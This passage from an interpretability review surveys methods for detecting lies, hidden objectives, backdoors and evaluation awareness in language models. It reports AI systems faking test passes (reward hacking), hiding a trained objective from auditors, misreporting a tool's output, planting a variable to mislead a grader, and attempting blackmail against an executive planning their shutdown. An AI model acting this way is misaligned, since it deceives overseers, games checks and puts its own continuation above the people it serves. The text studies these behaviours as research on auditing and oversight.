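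A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, so they carry more than an answer letter such as B. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

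This is strong evidence for the hierarchical account of sycophancy. The model uses the user's opinion to build the wrong answer, and someone watching for a true answer to turn false would see nothing unusual. But when the user asks only "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, different attention heads suppress the original answer and promote a new one, which is closer to overwriting.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect a user's error but agree anyway. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the attention heads that responded most to false statements were also among those that responded most to a user's wrong opinion. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B increased how often it agreed with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy in judging isolated facts. The heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with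 wrong opinions, although it can evidently judge facts without them.

Pandey also used the logit lens to compare trials in which a model gave in with trials in which it resisted. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26, where it was more than twice as large as at the end. The gap peaked at layer 30 of 32 in Mistral 7B and was largest at the end in Llama 3.1 70B. Pandey interprets an early peak as a sign that the model reaches the correct answer and later overrides it, and the lack of one in the largest model as a sign that the override is spread over many layers.

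But a gap between groups of trials doesn't show which answer the model favoured in either group. Suppose the score for the truth, relative to the false answer, is 10 at layer 19 when the model resists and -10 when it gives in, and that these scores are 4 and -5 at the end. The gap shrinks from 20 to 9, even though the model favoured the false answer at both points in the trials where it gave in.

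### Where a model prepares a lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie, with prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At these positions, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers, then the next formatting token at the last layer. The model was computing false answers before it reached the position where it would output one.

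The researchers then blocked parts of the computation in 200 such prompts:

| Depth | What the model needs in order to lie |
|---|---|
| Layers 1–15 | Feed-forward blocks at the formatting tokens |
| About layer 10 | Attention from these tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" |
| About layers 11–12 | Attention from these tokens to the instruction, such as "lie" |
| About layer 13 | Attention from the last token back to the formatting tokens |

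Blocking the early and middle feed-forward layers at these positions often made the model tell the truth. Most of the tests blocked five neighbouring layers at once, so the layer numbers are approximate. In a separate search, switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to its ordinary error rate. The same tests on truthful answers didn't show this use of the formatting tokens.

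The order fits the hierarchical account well, since the model combines the subject with the instruction and then uses the result to produce a false answer. It also means a monitor checking the middle layers for the truth might find "Sydney" instead.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. Its classifiers could predict whether a model would answer "true" or "false" from about layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the instructions were deceptive. The paper concludes that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. However, a model that always lies about true-or-false statements always gives the opposite of the truth, so a classifier trained only on its lies could predict the output either by reversing a record of the truth or by detecting a decision to answer falsely. High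 accuracy doesn't show which of these the middle layers contain.

### Classifiers that detect lying

A classifier might recognise lying from a model's activations, whatever the order of the steps. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intent to lie instead of the false statement. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations for simple facts, using paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it tests for a single direction in the residual stream.

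According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. They may have learned to separate factual from creative tasks. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes how detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a broad collection of lies, often fail on kinds of lie they weren't built for, especially if a reader couldn't recognise the lie from the transcript.

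A single direction may also not be enough to capture deception. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained a probe on six open models, deleted the direction the probe used, and trained another on what was left. Repeating this revealed several directions related to deception.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) examined what such a direction represents, using trials that included failed lies, in which a model was told to lie but gave a true answer. The paths of honest and lying runs began to separate at about layer 9. Along the direction that separates them, failed lies stayed with the successful ones, so the direction seems to reflect the instruction to lie and not whether the answer is false. A detector that used it would flag the true answers in failed lies. On a second direction, which separates successful lies from failed ones, the failed lies stayed with the honest answers.

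The most ambitious probes so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They gave up on detecting intent and aimed at knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Since nobody can look up a model's beliefs, they accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation itself contains clear evidence, such as a tool's output that contradicts the statement.
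- The model says the opposite when researchers remove the pressure to lie.
- The model's training would have failed unless it had learned the opposite.

Their training set has 163,016 conversations, mostly of the first kind. Each probe reads six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, rather than one best layer. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that can combine information across layers and tokens. To reduce bias from the topic, they can add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

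In a test with models trained to hide an objective, this probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. The true and false denials had the same wording, so the probe couldn't have relied on the text. It did much better than the failures on Liars' Bench would suggest, although the training conversations are largely artificial and only 5.5% contain written reasoning. But because the probe combines six layers, it doesn't show where the falsehood arises, and its success is compatible with both accounts.

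### A model that trusted its own sum

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to describe a vector in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model receives a vector from a layer about two thirds of the way up and writes a short description of it. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction:

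error = average of |original vector - rebuilt vector|^2

In the versions tested, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the text that led to each vector, which helps keep the descriptions readable.

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, even though it had been told to report results accurately. A reader of the transcript might suspect that Claude was concealing the tool's output.

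The descriptions suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool and later used its own result. They referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but didn't plan to deceive. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model had used its own earlier result. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for 92 from the tool's output.

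The test reverses the usual pattern, because Claude's answer was arithmetically correct and only what it said about the tool was false. A monitor comparing Claude's best estimate in the middle layers with its output would have found 491 in both.

The descriptions also have serious weaknesses as evidence, because they often contain invented details about the text and the training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than specific claims, and claims that recur over several tokens more than isolated ones. By that standard, a reference to deception at one token is weak evidence of deception. The lack of such a reference at earlier tokens is also weak evidence that there was no plan, because the method reads a single layer and may leave things out. The method shows the order of events across tokens, but not across layers.

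### Imitation, format, recalibration and lens errors

Suppose a lens does show a true answer in the middle layers and a false one at the output. At least four explanations don't involve deception, and researchers can test each one.

The model may be imitating its prompt. After a list of vegetables labelled "sport", "sport" is arguably the right continuation for "beet". Researchers can test this by changing the examples while keeping the question and anything the model might gain from lying the same. Liu found that when all eight examples had the same wrong label, putting one correct example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while putting it first had no effect. An intent to mislead would not obviously explain that difference. In a related control, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". The middle layers then did no better than chance,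 so their earlier accuracy had come from the meaning of the original labels.

Prompt format can also make a model look right in the middle layers and wrong at the output, if the late layers choose what kind of token comes next. At the formatting tokens in Huan and colleagues' experiment, the middle layers predicted a city and the last layer predicted a piece of the chat format. Similar switches occurred when the model was telling the truth. The underscores that displaced correct answers in Phi-4-Reasoning may have had a similar cause. To rule this out, researchers should read the prediction at the token where the model answers, compare only the possible answers, and repeat the test in several formats.

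Late layers may also adjust scores in ways unrelated to the truth. The chess network in Sandmann and colleagues' study shifted towards safer moves and lost some correct solutions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested language models on counting letters in words. Classifiers could recover the count from inside the models, but late components, above all the last feed-forward block, lowered the probability of the right number, even though the task gave the models no reason to answer falsely.

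The check for such recalibration is to measure the same change in honest runs. Let the lead be the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one. Then

excess drop = (middle lead - final lead) in the suspect run - (middle lead - final lead) in the honest run

If the lead falls from 2 to -1 in the suspect run and from 4 to 1.5 in the honest run, the suspect run's drop is only 0.5 larger (3 versus 2.5). The suspect run ends with a false answer mostly because it started with a smaller lead.

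The last possibility is that the correct answer was never there and the lens produced it, as Liu's results show could happen. In Llama 3.2 1B, after eight examples labelled "cat", the logit lens favoured "dog" for almost every item at layers 9 to 11 and for none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model found the correct answer and then overrode it. But "dog" was the correct answer for every item. With a balanced set of examples, the lens also favoured "dog" almost every time in the same layers, although the final output did so only 49% of the time. A lens biased towards "dog" in those layers, regardless of the text, would produce both patterns.

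Liu argues that comparing the two sets of examples controls for lens bias, but a bias that affects both equally would remain. Scoring items about cats in the same way would reveal it. Liu reversed the labels and found the same collapse in the final answers, but that doesn't test the middle layers. In Pythia 1B, Liu used activation patching to replace the attention outputs at three layers with those from a run with balanced examples, which restored nearly all of the lost probability of "dog". This shows where the false labels take effect, but not whether "dog" was present before.

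Researchers could test this more directly, without a lens, by copying the middle-layer vector at the answer position into a run of the same question that has no false examples or pressure to lie. They would also need to stop the later layers from attending to the rest of the prompt. If the model still gave the true answer, the vector must have contained it in a usable form.

### An intention before the answer

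A case that passed all four checks would show that the model had the true answer and gave a false one. That would be good evidence of a knowing falsehood, but deception also requires an aim to mislead. Huan and colleagues told the model to lie about Australia, so its answer misled nobody. An actor's lines and an answer in a game can also be knowingly false without being meant to mislead.

The hierarchical account suggests looking for the aim to deceive. A model that deceives someone should represent what the listener will believe, and the goal of making that belief false, before it selects its words. Changing this representation should change the answer. The representation should also be weak or absent when the model writes fiction or lies on request, cases where many existing probes raise false alarms.

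Failed lies could help test whether a model intends to lie. A model that tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth should still have the intention, so the finding in *Representations in Motion* is what we would expect if the model had one. But we would expect the same finding if the model had only recorded that the prompt told it to lie. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need cases in which a model misleads someone without being told to.

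Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have shown how to test causation with a related kind of representation. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the vector at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty" and converted the difference back into a vector. Adding this vector at that token made odd answers much more common, while a random vector had a smaller effect. So the model's answer depended on something it had represented earlier but never mentioned.

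They also report a possible intention to mislead. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and included a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The method sometimes invents details, so a description alone can't establish that this aim produced the variable. An edit like the one from "reward" to "penalty" could test whether it did.

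Some deception would leave no false answer at any layer. For example, a seller asked about a car's condition can mention its new tyres and leave out the failing brakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude true but misleading statements from what their probes should detect. If a model made such a statement, it could predict the same true sentence from the middle layers to the output, and only the intention would distinguish it from an honest reply.

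## Hidden objectives and unspoken strategy

To test whether a method can find a model's hidden objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. So they train a model organism, which is a model with a deliberate flaw, and test whether auditors who haven't been told about the flaw can discover it.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model could learn to exploit those mistakes instead of being helpful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a model with this aim. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on these biases and hide that it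 was doing so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. After training the model on the documents, they gave it pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the one that exploited more biases. They left out five biases that the model knew only from the documents, but it exploited those more often afterwards too. So it had probably learned something more general than a list of habits, such as an aim to do whatever reward models prefer. Finally, they trained it not to confess. After that, an automated interviewer almost never got the model to reveal its objective, even when the interviewer already knew what it was.

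In the original experiment, four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active, one of several techniques used in the experiment. It helped that Marks and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on the documents about the biases.

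Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard autoencoder without that training. They found a feature that was active when their model gave a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It also responded to the documents about the biases. If the hierarchical account is right, we would expect one abstract feature behind several unrelated habits. But in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor might not have recognised it. Switching the feature off would show whether the habits depend on it.

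People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that play it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses, while a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding it. In one run, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test confirmed it. This was only one of the model's habits, and the agent still had to work out what they had in common. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

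### "Reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to read the words the original model was disposed to say, now or later. They gave the model three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?", ones that invite one of the habits, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. At the start of each answer, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words at any of the middle layers.

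Both words appeared for all three kinds of prompt, most often for those that invited a habit. They never appeared in a control model without the hidden objective. At the same positions in the misaligned model, the logit lens showed neither word. Someone following the model's next-token prediction would therefore have missed the objective, even in the layers where the Jacobian lens showed it.

The logit lens works on some model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used it to recover a rule that researchers had trained into a model. Retraining made the model more capable and raised the accuracy of the recovered rule from 0.56 to 0.76.

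The result for "reward" and "bias" has two weaknesses. Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective when they chose the words to count, whereas an auditor would have had to notice them among words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The model was also trained on many documents about reward models and their biases, so the lens might be picking up that material rather than the model's objective. A better control would have been a model trained on the same documents that had not learned to act on them. A more direct test would be to delete the two words' directions and check whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes, as it should if those directions carry the objective.

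### Four stages of a reward-hacking model

A second model organism, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, shows how much difference the documents can make. It learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The cheating then spread to other kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of the model:

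| Version | Training so far |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training |
| After documents | Synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat |
| After coding practice | Reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, where the model learned to cheat |
| After safety training | Further training that fixed its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding tasks |

The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the middle layers. They read the lens at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the answer to begin with it, and over the first 20 tokens of the model's own answer.

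The deception words were most common at the forced "I". For example, when a user asked for a function to check credit card numbers, the baseline's readout there contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other versions' readouts were full of deception words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's representation of itself. None of the versions showed any sign of the disposition on prompts unrelated to code.

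Deception words were common after the model trained on the documents, before it had practised any cheating. Coding practice made them more common, and safety training made them less common but didn't eliminate them. The readout therefore partly tracks the model's behaviour, but deception words can also appear when a model has only read about cheating. An auditor who saw "fraud" in the readout at the start of an answer would have good reason to investigate, but wouldn't know whether the model was going to cheat.

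### What surfaced before a possible blackmail

Both of these models had acquired their flaws on purpose. Gurnee and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary production model, in a scenario where it works as an email assistant. It discovers that an executive is having an affair and that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. The Jacobian lens showed these words before the model had written anything:

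| What the model had just read | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (as in "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "self", "preservation" |
| A time stamp close to the shutdown | "destruction", "death" |
| The whole prompt, just before its reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

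The readout shows that the model detected an opportunity for blackmail, but not that it planned to act on it. A person reading these emails in a novel would also think of blackmail. In 180 runs, the model never attempted it.

The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To find out whether suspicion of a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers deleted the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", from the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

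| | Unchanged model | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Removing the directions that dispose a model to say "scenario" or "simulation" makes it less likely to write those words, which partly explains the drop in the first row. The second row is more informative. If the deletion had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall on the observed side by chance in only about one in 10,000 experiments. The runs share six prompts, so the true probability is higher. Deleting 28 unrelated words as a comparison would help rule out the possibility that damage from the deletion, rather than the loss of suspicion, made the model behave worse.

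In most runs with the directions deleted, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so suspicion of a test was only one cause of its good behaviour. The experiment supports the hierarchical account in the same way as the swap of a spider for an ant. The model first inferred that the situation was artificial, and removing that inference sometimes changed its decision. The missing experiment is to delete "leverage" and "threatening" from the runs that ended in blackmail and see whether the model still attempts it.

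### Searching for a goal as a feature

If the hierarchical account is right, a goal is an abstract feature at some depth in the model, and later layers use it to choose words. Auditors should look for it in the middle layers, trace which later features depend on it, and alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing this search on a disposition they had put in themselves. They took about 10,000 unfinished transcripts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model only on thoughtful answers to these questions. In later tests nobody asked it to reflect, but it behaved more honestly anyway, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readouts. The researchers then deleted the directions for these words. The scores below run from 0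 to 1, and higher is more dishonest:

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words deleted | Trained, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that it had invented a software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Resisting hidden instructions to deceive users | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the test about the invented bug, deleting the readable words reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the improvement depended on those words. In the other test, deleting them reduced the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three quarters of that improvement apparently depended on something else, even though the researchers knew what they had trained and could find the relevant words by comparing the model before and after training.

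The researchers give a reason this kind of search could fail altogether. Models can do practised tasks without using the concepts that the lens reads, as when Sonnet 4.5 kept writing Spanish after the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French". A misaligned behaviour might become just as automatic after enough training. If the reward-hacking model had cheated often enough, it might edit a test without representing anything as "fake", and an auditor would find no sign of the cheating in the middle layers.

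The lens could also miss a goal that affects the output differently each time. For example, an aim to get high scores from reward models makes "chocolate" more likely in a recipe and a decimal point more likely in a number. The lens favours directions with consistent effects, which Ostrow and colleagues confirmed in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The hidden objective that Marks and colleagues studied was perhaps easy to find because it has a short name, "reward", that the model might produce in many contexts.

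The lens can also produce false alarms. In an audit where Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with its own, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had come back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. An auditor has to find out what the later layers do with the word to tell whether it describes the situation or reflects an aim.

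A preference can even be readable in a model's layers without having any visible effect. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, and then forced its answer to begin with the option it liked less. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the middle layers. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had been made to choose.

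### Searching for a goal as a steady push

If each layer adjusts a prediction, as the refinement account holds, a hidden goal might consist of many small adjustments in the same direction and not exist as a separate concept in any layer. Auditors should then look for it by comparing the suspect model's layer-by-layer updates with those of a similar model that lacks the goal.

The residual sum gives a way to do this. Suppose that a recipe could continue with "chocolate" or "walnuts". If both models have the same unembedding, the extra push that layer l gives to "chocolate" in the suspect model is

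push(l) = (F_l in the suspect model - F_l in the reference model) · (u_chocolate - u_walnuts)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 60 layers raises the score of "chocolate" by an average of 0.05. Together they raise it by 3, which multiplies the odds of "chocolate" over "walnuts" by about 20. Suppose also that each layer's push varies between recipes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 recipes, the average push at one layer would be no larger than its standard error of 0.05, so no single layer would stand out. But if the layers vary independently, the standard error of the total is about 0.39, so the total push of 3 would be easy to detect.

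Such a push would not prove that the goal is spread over the layers, because a single early feature, "reward models like chocolate", could cause the same pattern if all the later layers read it. To distinguish the two, researchers could delete the candidate feature at an early layer. If the later pushes disappear, the later layers were reading the goal from that feature. If they remain, each layer has learned its own part of the goal.

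Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding what extra training has changed in a model. They built versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. One method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions that the difference writes most strongly into the residual stream at each layer. A lens then turns these directions into a ranked list of words, so if a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. With a refined version of the Jacobian lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

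That is a good result for a method that never sees the trigger, but the researchers needed to know the right word to calculate the score. They also designed backdoors to evade particular methods, and no method found all of them. With the ordinary Jacobian lens, the same unrelated words ranked high in many layers, which made the combined ranking worse. An auditor looking for an influence that recurs across layers could easily mistake these words for evidence of a goal.

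Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. For instance, one method ranked the trigger just as high in a control without a backdoor. Similar controls would help with the "reward" and "bias" readouts.

Comparing models would miss other things in the cases above. For the model of Marks and colleagues, it might reveal tendencies towards chocolate, bottled water and decimals but not the aim behind them. For the reward-hacking model, an auditor who compared versions on ordinary conversation might find nothing, because the deception words appeared only on coding prompts. The blackmail attempts depended on a conclusion the model had drawn from one long prompt, so an average over many other texts would hardly show it. Sonnet 4.5 also has no obvious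 model to be compared with, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that the same is true of many frontier models.

### Traits, characters and the layers where they act

Between a single goal and a general push are traits such as honesty, which researchers often represent as one direction. They record the residual stream at a chosen layer for two contrasting sets of texts and subtract the averages:

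trait direction = average of h(l) for honest answers - average of h(l) for dishonest answers

Adding a multiple of this vector to the stream while the model writes is called steering. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested steering on models with hidden behaviours, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. They added the vectors at layer 40 of 80, at every token. Steering towards honesty didn't help an AI auditor find the hidden behaviour. The auditor succeeded 22.3% of the time with this steering, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. A vector made from prompts that had led models to confess worked better, beating chatting alone on 8 of 14 behaviours.

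A steering result at layer 40 doesn't show that honesty arises there, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward and any of the next 40 layers may be the one that responds to it. To locate the trait, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment at every layer, each time removing the vector a few layers later.

A model's character also has a direction in its activation space. Studies that Gurnee and colleagues cite found that models represent the Assistant, the character that answers users, much as they represent other people and fictional characters. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads such directions with the Jacobian lens. The paper approximates each direction as a sum of a few word vectors and ranks all the words by how well they align with the direction. Both methods describe the character in words the model might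 use.

Comparisons between Sonnet 4.5 and its base model, the version before training as an assistant, suggest that the assistant character influences the middle layers even before the model begins its reply. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. While processing the user's sentence, the trained model had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its readout, while the base model had "pain", "now" and "feels". When the trained model played one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the readout at the token that begins its turn, but they never did in the base model.

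So assistant training seems to have added an assessment that the model makes in the middle layers and can use when it answers. This fits the hierarchical account. But these readouts come from the Jacobian lens, which is designed to find concepts like these. If training also made many small changes to the updates at every layer, this comparison wouldn't show them.

### Testing the lens as an auditing tool

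Gurnee and colleagues gave the Jacobian lens to an AI auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well as an auditor using natural language autoencoders, which describe a vector in sentences. It did much worse on the transcript where the model was asked for an odd number but even numbers earned a reward. The lens showed "reward", but the auditor could not tell from a list of words whether the model had represented the fact that its answer earned the reward. The right answers for this test came from the autoencoders, which gave that method an advantage.

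The lens also agreed well with other methods when Gurnee and colleagues used it to detect a model's suspicion that it was being tested. They scored each position by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" stood out against a hundred unrelated words. The score had an AUC of 0.853 for picking out the positions that the sentence method had flagged. This means that a randomly chosen flagged position had about an 85% probability of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, compared with 50% by chance.

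An independent test was less encouraging. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict from the start of the model's turn whether the model would produce a particular marker:

| Set of prompts | Anthropic's words | Longer list of words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |

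With Anthropic's words, the lens was close to chance on three of the four sets. The longer list did much better on the same vectors, so the vectors contained the information, but whether the researchers could see it depended on the choice of words. This is a serious problem for anyone searching for a goal they can't name in advance.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on small models with harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways, adjusting the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. The training method still greatly affected how easily the lens and three other methods found a quirk, but no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to find. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers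 had mixed them into the model's normal training instead of adding them at the end.

The quirks were even harder to identify when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. An AI system that answers questions about internal vectors identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% in models trained directly, and the lens results followed a similar trend. Comparing the model with its original version generally gave the best results. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may represent their quirks in a more readable way.

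How a model learned its flaw also matters for interpreting the two successes with the Jacobian lens. Both models had been trained on documents that described their behaviour, and in *AuditBench* such models were the easiest to audit. On the document-trained models with milder training against confessing, tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. The benchmark's best tool raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% without examining the audited model's internals. It used a second model to write many opening passages for the audited model to continue. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested the logit lens, which hardly helped, but not the Jacobian lens.

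Some model organisms also lack the flaw that auditors are supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so if a method finds nothing in one of the other six, the goal may be too weak to find.

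*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues for model organisms that acquire a flaw in the way a real model plausibly might, because the internal representations of the model organism and the real model should then be more alike. Its example is the reward-hacking model of MacDiarmid and colleagues, and it aims to make a version that other researchers can study. Researchers could then try to distinguish between the two accounts of a goal by deleting the readable deception words at one layer and measuring whether later layers still push the model towards cheating.
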